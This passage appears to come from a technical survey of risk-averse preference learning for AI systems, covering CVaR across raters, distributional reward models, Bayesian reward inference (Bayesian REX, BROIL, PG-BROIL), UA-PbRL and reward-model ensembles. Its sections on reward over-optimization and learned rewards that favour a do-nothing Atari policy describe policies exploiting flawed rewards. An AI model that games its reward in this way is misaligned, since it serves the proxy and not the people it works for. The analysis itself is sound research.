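Single anonymous labels reveal only the average preference. Repeated labels from each person also reveal persistent disagreement, which Saravanan and colleagues define as the variance across people of each person's average label, with labels scored +1 or −1. This variance equals twice the gap between the first two columns of percentages, so it is 1 for the two camps and 0 otherwise. Abstentions reveal how many people have no preference. A designer needs both repeated labels and abstentions to separate all three explanations and mixtures of them.

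The ambiguity remains when the split is uneven. If X wins 70% of single labels, persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of people could have no preference. The right response depends on the cause of the split. A designer should average out noise, but might give two camps different answers, and might ask for more information if people have no clear preference.

The repeated-label method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable opinion. This assumption can fail in practice, because someone who remembers an arbitrary first answer and repeats it will appear to have a firm view.

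Even accurate data from repeated comparisons reveal little about how much the worst-off people lose. If two camps value X at 4 and −4 relative to Y, each person contradicts themselves on about 3.5% of repeats, and persistent disagreement is 0.93. At 20 and −20, people almost never contradict themselves, but persistent disagreement rises only to about 1, while CVaR at 0.5 falls from −4 to −20.

### Comparing one person's reward with another's

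CVaR across people also requires a common zero point for their rewards. No number of comparisons can provide one, because each person's labels determine that person's rewards only up to a constant. Similarly, same-prompt labels leave an unknown constant for each prompt.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers reward by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises the average reward by 1.2 units.

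If leaving the grant out counts as zero for everyone, mentioning it has a CVaR across people of −1 at α = 0.2, so leaving it out ranks higher under CVaR. If mentioning it counts as zero instead, leaving it out has a CVaR of −10, so mentioning it ranks higher. The labels are the same in both cases, and mentioning the grant has the higher mean in both.

Regret doesn't depend on where each group's reward scale has its zero, because it uses only differences between rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues define a group's regret as how much less reward it gets than it would under the best policy for that group, and they train a policy to minimize the largest regret. In the grant example, the largest regret is 1 if the chatbot mentions the grant and 10 if it doesn't. On survey answers from four countries, their method had a largest regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single model trained on everyone's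 labels. Comparing regret across groups still requires a common unit, because doubling a group's rewards doubles its regret.

### Differences that raters miss

Raters may also split evenly because they overlook an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of choosing one response over another as

log-odds = default + attention × reward difference

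The default covers influences unrelated to the intended reward, such as a liking for familiar formats. Attention is a nonnegative multiplier that can differ between pairs. If 73% of raters choose X, the log-odds are about 1. This could result from a reward difference of 1 with attention 1, a difference of 10 with attention 0.1, or no difference and a default of 1.

Xing proves that if defaults and attention can vary freely between pairs, any set of rewards fits any set of preference probabilities. Even without defaults, the labels restrict only the order of the rewards. Repeated labels don't help, because they only estimate the same log-odds more precisely. This is a serious problem for tail criteria, because if raters rarely notice a dangerous error in a fluent response, that response gets nearly the same reward as a sound one and never enters the estimated tail.

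Attention also varies between people. Xing analyzed an earlier experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the true differences were known. The same difference changed some participants' log-odds up to six times as much as others'. A careless rater with a strong preference can therefore make similar choices to a careful rater with a weak one.

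Response times added information about the size of the difference. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task tested perception, so it provides indirect evidence about preference labels.

### Mixed labels and the Borda count

Most training pipelines ignore these distinctions and fit one reward model to everyone's labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards then rank responses by Borda count, each response's average win rate against the alternatives. They assume that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each response any reward.

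Suppose raters make no mistakes, and 60% of them prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while the other 40% prefer Y to Z and Z to X.

| Response | Wins against the others | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% | 1.24 |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% | 1.55 |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks Y first, although X beats both alternatives. Y leads only because of its comparisons with Z, so X would rank first if the designer removed Z from the data. The 60% group could also get X to the top by claiming to prefer Z to Y, since that would cut Y's Borda count to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

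Differences in attention can produce the same reversal. In one of Xing's examples, the best of three responses beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the middle response first because its average win rate is 64%, compared with 60% for the best response.

The Borda count averages each response's percentile in different people's rankings, so, like the win rate, it doesn't depend on how bad a response is for the people who rank it last. *The Sign Estimator* makes the related criticism that standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. In the grant example, the reward model would rank omitting the grant highest, because 80% of users prefer that.

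Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from such labels. The two rankings agree if the variation between people is independent across responses and follows the same well-behaved distribution for each. But that assumption excludes unusually divisive responses, which are the ones that matter for CVaR across people.

The problem remains without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on the labels, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

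Real votes can contain patterns that no single set of rewards explains. Using 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 32 chatbots, Xing rejected the hypothesis that one score per chatbot generated the results (p = 0.008). The misfit was small and could come from combining votes from different people and prompts, as well as from limited attention.

### A distribution of rewards for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of one number. The distribution is meant to represent how the response's value varies with anything missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. One version outputs the mean μ and standard deviation s of a normal distribution. Another outputs probabilities for a fixed list of evenly spaced reward values.

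The model trains on ordinary labels by maximum likelihood. It assumes that a rater draws one reward from each response's distribution and picks the response with the higher draw. For the normal version,

P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A divisive response should win less often than its mean suggests against poor responses and lose less often against good ones. Raising its standard deviation brings both predictions closer to 50%, so the model can learn the spread from labels alone.

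The designer can then rank responses by a low quantile. Suppose one response has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5, and another has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The first wins 74% of comparisons but ranks below the second by 0.01-quantile, which is −2.49 for the first and −1.16 for the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Responses below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone, while those from 0.8 up were worth twice their number to half the raters and nothing to the rest. A response numbered 0.9 therefore had an average value of 0.9, but its Borda count was only 50%, the same as a response worth 0.4 to everyone. The distributional model correctly gave the divisive responses a high variance.

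In a public dataset of chatbot conversations, raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models were trained without information about which criterion applied to each pair. The version that models reward as a normal distribution attributed 47% of the variation in reward to hidden factors when trained on all the data, compared with 11% for the helpfulness labels alone and 23% for the harmlessness labels alone.

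In the version with a fixed list of values, ranking by the 0.01-quantile instead of the mean cut the share of test prompts on which an unsafe response outscored a safe one from 32.1% to 13.4%. An ordinary reward model's share was 25.1%. The fixed-list version's accuracy at picking the more helpful response stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. In the normal version, the same change lowered this accuracy from 68.4% to 66.4%.

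The method assumes a particular distribution shape and independence between the two draws, and neither assumption can be fully checked from the labels. The draws are often not independent, because one person evaluates both responses. When every pair splits 50/50, equal means fit perfectly whatever the standard deviations are, so the method cannot distinguish the indifferent population from the bundled or opposed one. Inconsistent labels also raise the estimated spread of a response that is merely hard to judge.

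In the version with fixed values, it matters whether the ranking uses a quantile or CVaR. The likelihood depends only on which draw is higher, so stretching the gaps between the values doesn't change it. As with error-free labels, this stretching can change a ranking by CVaR but not one by quantile.

### Ratings from several people

Quantile reward models usually learn from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. They predict several quantiles of a response's rating, and training penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 0.1-quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for predicting one point too high and 0.1 for predicting one point too low, so the average penalty is lowest when 10% of ratings fall below the prediction. The average of the predicted quantiles up to α estimates CVaR at level α.

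Ratings can distinguish the two populations described at the start of this section. On a five-point scale, everyone in the indifferent population might rate X at 3, while the two camps in the divided population rate it at 1 and 5. The mean is 3 in both populations, but CVaR at 0.5 is 3 in the indifferent population and 1 in the divided one.

Ratings have a common zero and unit, which comparisons lack, but only if people use the rating scale in the same way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one user rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another rates the same films 7, 8 and 9. A quantile model would treat this as strong disagreement, even though both users rank the films in the same order. The predicted spread also includes differences between responses that the model can't distinguish.

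DARC, introduced by Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *DARC*, applies risk aversion to ratings without retraining the language model. The model generates several candidate responses to a prompt, and DARC picks the one with the highest entropic value,

V(R) = −(1/λ)·log E[e^(−λR)]

where R is the satisfaction of a randomly chosen rater and λ > 0 sets the degree of caution. As λ approaches 0, V approaches the mean, and as λ grows, it approaches the lowest rating. With λ = 1, a response that everyone rates at 3 has a value of 3. One that half the raters give 1 and half give 6 has a higher mean, 3.5, but a value of only 1.69, so DARC rejects it. The designer can also cap the gap between the mean and V, which is 1.81 for the divisive response.

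Like CVaR, the entropic value gives dissatisfied raters extra weight, but the weight falls smoothly as satisfaction rises instead of dropping to zero at a cutoff. Zou and colleagues say that their lower bounds on average satisfaction are not equivalent to CVaR. They recommend the entropic value for learned rewards because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. Rescaling the scores can change it, however, because doubling every score has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ.

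Few deployed systems have several human ratings for each candidate. Without them, DARC perturbs a reward model and uses the variation in its scores as a proxy for human disagreement. Zou and colleagues checked the proxy against held-out human ratings, and they report less disagreement and better results on the worst prompts, with competitive average quality. They extend their guarantees for independent human ratings to the proxy only when it closely tracks the statistics those ratings would give. A reward model's scores may also vary because it has seen too few similar examples, and more labels could remove that uncertainty without changing how much people disagree.

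## Applying CVaR to uncertainty about the reward

An agent can do badly because it is unlucky or because its reward model is wrong. In the first case, called aleatoric risk, the designer knows what every trajectory is worth, but chance produces a poor one. In the second, called epistemic risk, the agent may do exactly what its training encouraged on every run, and people may dislike the result every time. Researchers apply CVaR to both, often in the same notation.

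Suppose two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, fit the labels collected so far, and the designer gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Policy P always earns 10 under r₁ and −10 under r₂. Policy Q earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, whichever function is right. Both policies have the same overall return distribution, with a 90% chance of earning 10 and a 10% chance of earning −10.

| | P | Q |
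|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 8 | 8 |
| CVaR at 0.1 of the overall return distribution | −10 | −10 |
| CVaR at 0.1 over reward functions, of the expected return | −10 | 8 |
| CVaR at 0.1 over outcomes, averaged over reward functions | 8 | −10 |

The third row gives the expected return under each reward function, averaged over the worst tenth of reward functions. Q has an expected return of 8 under both functions, so it scores 8. The last row gives the average return in the worst tenth of outcomes under each reward function, averaged over all reward functions. P's return doesn't vary under a given reward function, so it scores 10 under r₁ and −10 under r₂, which average to 8 when weighted by probability.

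Repeating the task averages out Q's risk but not P's. Over 1,000 runs, Q earns about 8,000 in total, while P either gains 10,000 or loses 10,000. Labels can reduce P's risk, but no number of them would change Q's. Suppose raters compare two trajectories whose returns differ by 2 under r₁ and by −2 under r₂. Each label in favour of the first trajectory multiplies the odds of r₁ by e² ≈ 7.4. Two such labels reduce the probability of r₂ to 0.2% and raise P's CVaR over reward functions to 9.6, above Q's 8.

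Most work on risk-averse language models addresses randomness in the model's responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues, for example, average over the responses that one fixed reward model scores lowest. Their criterion does not protect against that reward model overrating a bad response.

### A posterior from rankings

CVaR over reward functions needs a list of plausible functions and their probabilities. Bayes' rule supplies both:

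posterior(r) ∝ prior(r) × Π σ((r(winner) − r(loser))/s), multiplied over the labelled pairs

Here, s is the assumed noise scale of the raters. Earlier Bayesian methods learned from demonstrations alone and had to find the best behaviour under every candidate reward function. In an Atari game, a single candidate took more than ten hours on a graphics processor. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) removed this step by using rankings, because the formula requires only the returns of the ranked trajectories.

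The method Bayesian REX starts with 12 mediocre runs of a game, ranked by score, which give 66 pairs to compare. A neural network learns to compress each game state into 64 numbers, or features, by training on the rankings and on side tasks such as predicting the next state. The method then freezes the network and assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features, so only the 64 weights remain unknown.

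Markov chain Monte Carlo samples these weights. At each step, it proposes a small random change to them. It accepts any change that raises the posterior probability, and others with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. Each run's features need to be summed only once, so checking a candidate takes little computation, and drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

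The researchers then calculated the expected return of several policies under every sampled reward function and took the 5th percentile for each policy. This is VaR at 0.05 over reward functions, not CVaR, but it serves the same purpose. The table compares a competent player, a policy that does nothing, and a policy trained on the most probable reward function. The last column gives the 5th percentile after the researchers added one or two ranked runs.

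| Game and policy | True score | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | After extra rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, competent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 | – |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 | – |
| Breakout, competent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Breakout, most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370 | 289 |
| Seaquest, competent | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
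| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 2,472 | 843 | −578 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game going for nearly 100,000 steps, and the learned rewards mostly favour long games. This policy has a higher mean return than the competent player, but its low 5th percentile reveals the problem. In Seaquest, the 5th percentile doesn't reveal the same problem, because nearly all the sampled reward functions favour survival. In Breakout, the policy that is by far the best has the lowest 5th percentile. None of the ranked runs had scored above 32, so the data could not show whether breaking many more bricks was good.

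Adding one ranked run fixed the problem in Seaquest, and adding two fixed it in Breakout. The low tail therefore helped show where to collect labels, even when it was a poor guide to which policy was best.

### Training on the mean and the tail together

In the same year, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, turned the posterior into a training objective, known as BROIL. Write V(π, r) for the expected return of policy π under reward function r. The objective is

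maximize over π: λ·E[V(π, r)] + (1 − λ)·CVaR_α(V(π, r)), with r drawn from the posterior

At λ = 1 the agent maximizes its average return over the posterior, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst fraction α of reward functions. Earlier robust methods usually planned for the single worst function. Brown, Niekum and Petrik consider that too cautious, since such an agent might avoid an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it was lava. They also warn that optimizing only the tail and ignoring the mean could produce a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

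For a small problem with known dynamics, solving a linear program gives the policy with the best CVaR. Its variables include how often the policy takes each action in each state, and expected return is linear in these frequencies under every reward function. The threshold formula for CVaR adds a variable for the threshold, one for the shortfall below it under each sampled reward function, and linear constraints.

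One experiment concerned a factory machine that ages through four states. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is usually cheap but may be very expensive in an old machine. With 2,000 sampled cost functions, the policy for the mean never replaced anything. The policy for CVaR at α = 0.01 always replaced parts in the oldest state and did so some of the time in the middle two. (The paper writes this level as 0.99.)

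Randomizing between policies can raise the CVaR over reward functions, although it cannot raise the static CVaR of outcomes above that of the better policy. Suppose one policy earns 10 under r₁ and −10 under r₂, another earns the reverse, and r₁ and r₂ are equally likely. At α = 0.5, each policy has a CVaR over reward functions of −10. Choosing between them with a coin flip gives an expected return of 0 under both reward functions, so the CVaR is 0.

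Brown, Niekum and Petrik also tried measuring each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's. In a grid world, the demonstrator had walked only on white squares, which left the penalty for red squares unclear. At λ = 0, the policy optimized for absolute return took a shortcut through a red square, since white squares might carry a high penalty too. The policy optimized for relative return avoided red squares entirely.

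Subtracting a baseline also deals with a problem specific to preference data, which do not determine each reward function's zero point. In the opening example, adding 20 to every return under r₂ changes no label. But P then earns 10 under both functions, while Q averages 8 under r₁ and 28 under r₂, so P now has the higher CVaR over reward functions. Measuring returns relative to a fixed policy cancels the added constant, but the ranking depends on which policy the designer chooses. Relative to Q, the CVaR at 0.1 is −18 for P and 0 for Q, so Q ranks first. Relative to P, it is 0 for P and −2 for Q, so P ranks first.

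The linear program does not work for continuous movements or unknown dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore developed a version called PG-BROIL that improves a policy step by step:

1. Run the current policy and score the same trajectories under every sampled reward function.
2. Find the α-quantile of the resulting expected returns.
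3. Update the policy, giving reward functions at or below the quantile a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/α and the others a weight of λ.

With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.05, a reward function in the tail gets six times the weight of one outside it. Scoring under many reward functions takes more computation but no extra runs.

In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up trash without leaving a white area, and learned from just three preferences between pairs of runs. In another, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a region that none of the demonstrations had visited, and learned from five preferences. The table gives averages per episode.

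| Method | Trash collected | Steps outside the white area | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| CVaR over outcomes (RAIL) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

Javed and colleagues suggest that the most likely reward function gave the trash robot a little reward for staying in the white area, so the robot stayed there instead of collecting trash. Other plausible functions penalized staying there, so an agent that hedged across the plausible functions had to collect trash. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 from three preferences, and no other method scored above 1.7.

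The comparison somewhat favors PG-BROIL. Javed and colleagues report the best λ for the trash and boxing tasks, and the values ranged from 0.15 to 0.8 across the three tests, so a designer would not know in advance which one to use. RAIL learns by imitation and received only the better run of each pair, so its poor results are weak evidence against CVaR over outcomes. PG-BROIL's training also became unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation test, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2.

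### A reward distribution for each trajectory

In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) model uncertainty about the reward of each trajectory instead of uncertainty about whole reward functions. Their method, UA-PbRL, learns from a fixed dataset in which some trajectories appear in many comparisons and others in few. A trajectory that wins its only comparison has an infinite maximum-likelihood reward, although one win is weak evidence.

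UA-PbRL gives the average trajectory a reward of 0 and adds a prior, which acts like a wins and b losses against that average. If all of a trajectory's real opponents are average, its most probable reward is

r = log((a + wins)/(b + losses))

With a = b = 1, winning one comparison out of one gives a reward of 0.69, and winning nine out of nine gives 2.30. When opponents differ, the algorithm repeats an update that accounts for their current rewards. Xu and colleagues prove that, if a maximum exists, this converges from any starting point to the maximum a posteriori (MAP) rewards, which are the most probable rewards given the prior and the labels. The values of a and b come from a network trained on the same comparisons, so each label influences the result twice.

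The reward model is a transformer that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each step's reward. Training draws sample rewards from the model, improves their total with a fixed number of MAP updates, and fits the model to the improved totals.

A second network predicts the quantiles of the return after each action. It learns them with a distributional Bellman operator, which adds a sampled reward for the current step to the discounted return distribution from the next state. The policy then chooses actions to optimize static CVaR, using a threshold that it adjusts as it receives rewards.

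The resulting tail mixes several kinds of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues attribute the spread in rewards to sparse comparisons. But *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version, attributes the randomness in the labels to people's diverse backgrounds, and more labels would not remove that randomness. The return distribution also includes randomness from the environment.

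Part of the spread comes from stopping the MAP updates early. If the updates ran to convergence, every sample would end at the same value, leaving no spread to learn. Xu and colleagues argue that the unfinished updates are still informative because a stronger prior brings the samples closer together. That relationship isn't reliable. If all opponents are average and their rewards stay fixed at 0, a single update reaches the maximum, so the spread is zero whether there has been one comparison or a hundred.

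The Bellman operator also treats each step's reward as a new random draw, but a reward model's errors usually repeat. Suppose the reward at each of 100 similar steps is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one unit. The return then has a standard deviation of 100 if the error is the same at every step, but only 10 if the errors are independent, because independent errors largely cancel.

UA-PbRL nevertheless did well in experiments. In simulated navigation tasks, Xu and colleagues added noise to movement in risky regions, so the trajectories there varied more and were compared less often. The table shows results for a four-legged robot.

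| Method | Mean return | CVaR at 0.1 | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, mean objective | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 |
| Five-model ensemble, risk-averse objective | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51.2 |
| UA-PbRL with mean objective | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 |
| UA-PbRL with uniform prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44.4 |
| Full UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |

Both the learned prior and the CVaR objective contributed. More caution was not always better, since lowering α from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the mean return to −2,084 and the CVaR at 0.1 to −2,420. The test cannot distinguish the risk due to noisy movement from the risk due to sparse labels, because both occur in the same regions.

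UA-PbRL had the highest CVaR at 0.1 on each of four other robot tasks that used real human labels. In one walking task it reached 932, compared with 601 for the risk-averse ensemble and 270 for the ordinary method. These environments penalized risky movements at random, so an agent could also do well by avoiding those movements.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the language models TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B on safety-focused preferences and had GPT-4o judge the answers to 280 potentially harmful prompts. UA-PbRL beat the original TinyLlama and Llama-3 models 61.1% and 65.7% of the time, respectively, compared with 53.2% and 59.3% for ordinary RLHF. Distributional preference learning, which models hidden differences between raters, scored 60.7% and 62.9%. With 280 prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 3 points, so UA-PbRL's lead over distributional preference learning could easily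 be due to chance.

### Ensembles of reward models

Designers can represent uncertainty with less computation by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. They then combine the models' scores for each response into one conservative score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two popular rules for doing this. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, so a response gets an inflated reward only if every model overrates it. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds reward uncertainty into policy training, estimating it either with ensembles or by prompting language models.

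*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rules are special cases or approximations of the entropic value, which DARC applies to disagreement among raters. The worst-case rule is the limit of the entropic value as the degree of caution, λ, grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the entropic value equals the mean minus λ/2 times the variance.

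For example, suppose eight of ten models give a response 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. At λ = 4, the entropic value is −1.60, but the variance rule gives −3.92, which is lower than any model's score. CVaR at α = 0.5 gives 0.4, and at any α up to 0.2 it gives −2, as the worst-case rule does. With a typical ensemble of five, CVaR at 0.1 is the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues recommend CVaR for heavy-tailed reward distributions, where the entropic value is hard to estimate, but five scores give little information about a tail.

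Applying caution to each response separately is stricter than applying it to the whole policy, as BROIL does. Suppose one reward model scores two responses at 1 and −1, and another scores them at −1 and 1. The worst-case rule gives both responses −1, so it favours a third response that both models score at −0.5. A policy that gives each of the first two responses half the time has an expected reward of 0 under either model, so BROIL would choose it even at λ = 0.

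### When the posterior is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a CVaR is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it, and designers rarely have good ones. If the designer in the opening example had given r₂ a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, P's mean would rise from 8 to 9.8, while its CVaR over reward functions would rise from −10 to 8. The CVaR also depends on the assumed noise scale s. The two labels that raised P's CVaR to 9.6 would raise it only to −3.9 if the designer set s to 10 instead of 1.

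In the robot-arm experiment, the labels contained no information about the unknown region, so the sampled weights for it ranged from −1 to 1. The agent's caution there came entirely from the prior. This caution was sensible for a possible hazard, but the same prior would also keep an agent away from an unfamiliar improvement. Xu and colleagues expect risk aversion to make language models safer because harmful text is rare in the training data and therefore uncertain, but unusually good answers are also rare, so risk aversion could discourage them too.

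Ensembles can make an agent too cautious in the same way. Brown, Coleman and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five networks on five Atari games. The ensemble's 5th percentile correctly ranked doing nothing below all four ordinary policies in every game. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest it also ranked the best of those four policies below the worst. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network, failed to flag the do-nothing policy in three games. Both estimates pooled many runs of each policy, so they mixed uncertainty about the reward with random variation between runs.

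*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ensemble and Bayesian methods for language models and finds that the size and starting point of the underlying model matter most. It concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices, especially starting with a model already tuned to predict rewards. Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the typical relative error is 71% with five models.

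One way to limit the damage from a bad posterior is to give the tail only part of the weight, as BROIL does, but this requires choosing λ. Another approach is to check the uncertainty estimates against data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of each interval from errors on held-out examples so that the intervals contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less true as training moves the policy toward responses unlike those in the data.

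Collecting more labels is the most direct way to reduce this risk, as the repaired Atari rankings show, and it works only because the risk comes from missing information. Even with more labels, the true reward has to be among the candidates. If the features leave out something people care about, every sampled reward function will ignore it, and a policy can score well on CVaR while doing what people object to.

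## Learning a policy with high static CVaR from comparisons

Even if the designer knows the exact reward of every trajectory, finding the policy with the highest static CVaR is harder than finding the one with the highest mean. Ordinary planning works backwards from the last step, finding the best action in each state. This works for the mean because the reward already collected adds the same amount to the expected return of every action. Under static CVaR, the best next action can depend on that reward.

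### Why past reward matters

Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 6 with equal probability. It then chooses between a safe option that pays 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. It has four deterministic policies:

| After 0 | After 6 | Possible returns | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 4 or 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 6, 10 or 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Safe | Gamble | 4 (half the time), 6 or 16 | 7.5 | 4 |
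| Gamble | Safe | 0 (a quarter of the time) or 10 | 7.5 | 5 |

The best policy under CVaR gambles after a 0 and takes the safe option after a 6. After a 0, the run belongs to the worst half whatever the agent does, so only the average of the second payment matters, and the gamble averages 5. After a 6, the safe option guarantees a return of 10, while the gamble could leave the agent with 6 and lower the average of the worst half. An agent that forgets its first reward can't tell these cases apart, so its best possible CVaR is 4.

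An agent that recalculated CVaR after the first reward would abandon the plan that was best at the start. Whatever the first reward was, the CVaR of the second reward at level 0.5 is 4 for the safe option and 0 for the gamble, so the agent would always choose the safe option. This property of CVaR is called time inconsistency.

### Extending the state with a remaining threshold

The threshold formula for CVaR provides a repair. Applied to the best policy, it reads

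max over π of CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over π of E[(b − R)⁺] }

The inner problem, minimizing the expected shortfall below a fixed b, involves only an ordinary expectation. The agent starts with the threshold b and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Whatever is left at the end is the shortfall, or zero if the remainder is negative. If the planner treats the pair (state, remaining threshold) as the state, it can work backwards as usual:

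V(s, b) = b⁺ after the last step, and V(s, b) = min over actions of E[V(s′, b − reward)] before it

Here s′ is the next state. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) proved that the remaining threshold is all the agent needs to know about the past, and Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove it for problems with a fixed number of steps.

In the example, the gamble has a smaller expected shortfall than the safe option when the remaining threshold is above 8. The table shows the solution to the inner problem for several starting thresholds.

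| Starting b | Best action after 0 | Best action after 6 | Expected shortfall | b − shortfall/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safe | Either | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | Safe | Either | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | Gamble | Safe | 2.5 | 5 |
| 16 | Gamble | Gamble | 8 | 0 |

The outer search picks b = 10 and recovers the best policy, which has a CVaR of 5. The search has to cover the whole range of thresholds because the best policy changes with b, so the objective may not rise to one peak as it does for a single policy. Here it stays at 4 for every b from 4 to 8 before rising again, so a search that increased b only while the objective improved could stop too early.

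The shortfall column doesn't depend on α, so the same table also gives the best threshold at other risk levels. At α = 0.25 the best threshold is 4, and the agent plays safe after a 0. At α = 1 the best threshold is 16, and the agent always gambles, which maximizes the mean.

The method's drawback is an extra continuous variable. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) rounds the threshold to a grid and solves for all the grid values at once. A simulated robot had to cross cratered terrain without wasting fuel. Planning with known dynamics and learning from experience gave closely matching results at most risk levels, with small differences for α between 0.5 and 0.6.

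Chow and colleagues proposed another extension in 2015 that tracks a running risk level instead of a threshold. It seemed easier to compute because risk levels lie between 0 and 1, but it can choose the wrong policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a case in which this method predicts a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and shows that the loss from such mistakes is unbounded. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* traces the failure to the method itself. In one of its examples, no single policy based on the state and the running risk level is optimal for every initial α.

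### How RA-PbRL chooses what to compare

An agent that learns from comparisons isn't given the rewards and may not be told how its actions change the environment. RA-PbRL, an algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, learns both. It assumes that a trajectory's reward lies between 0 and 1 and is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights.

Each episode has five steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from past runs, and keep every transition model close enough to the observed frequencies.
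2. Fit the reward weights to the labels by least squares, and keep every reward function whose predicted label probabilities on past pairs are close to those of the fit.
3. Discard policies that can no longer be best. A policy stays if, against each rival, some permitted combination of rewards and transitions gives it at least as high a CVaR.
4. From the remaining policies, choose the two with the largest possible difference in CVaR under any permitted combination.
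5. Run each of the two once and get one label for the pair of trajectories.

If one policy has a CVaR of at most 0.4 under every permitted model and another always has at least 0.5, the algorithm discards the first. If two policies both remain, each could still be at least as good as the other, so a large possible difference between them means that the permitted models give conflicting comparisons, and running the pair is informative. The true rewards and transitions stay within the permitted sets with high probability, and when they do, the algorithm never discards the best policy.

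Step 1 leaves a wide margin for error. With four states, three actions, six steps and 1,000 episodes, the formula at 95% confidence allows about 17% of the probability to move between next states, even after 1,000 visits to the same state and action.

The algorithm chooses policies by their worst outcomes, but the rater sees only one trajectory from each policy. At α = 0.05, about 90% of pairs contain no trajectory from either policy's worst 5%. Labels on typical trajectories can still help if bad trajectories share their features, because a feature has the same weight in both. If a feature occurs only in bad trajectories, the algorithm can learn its weight only from the rare pairs that include one.

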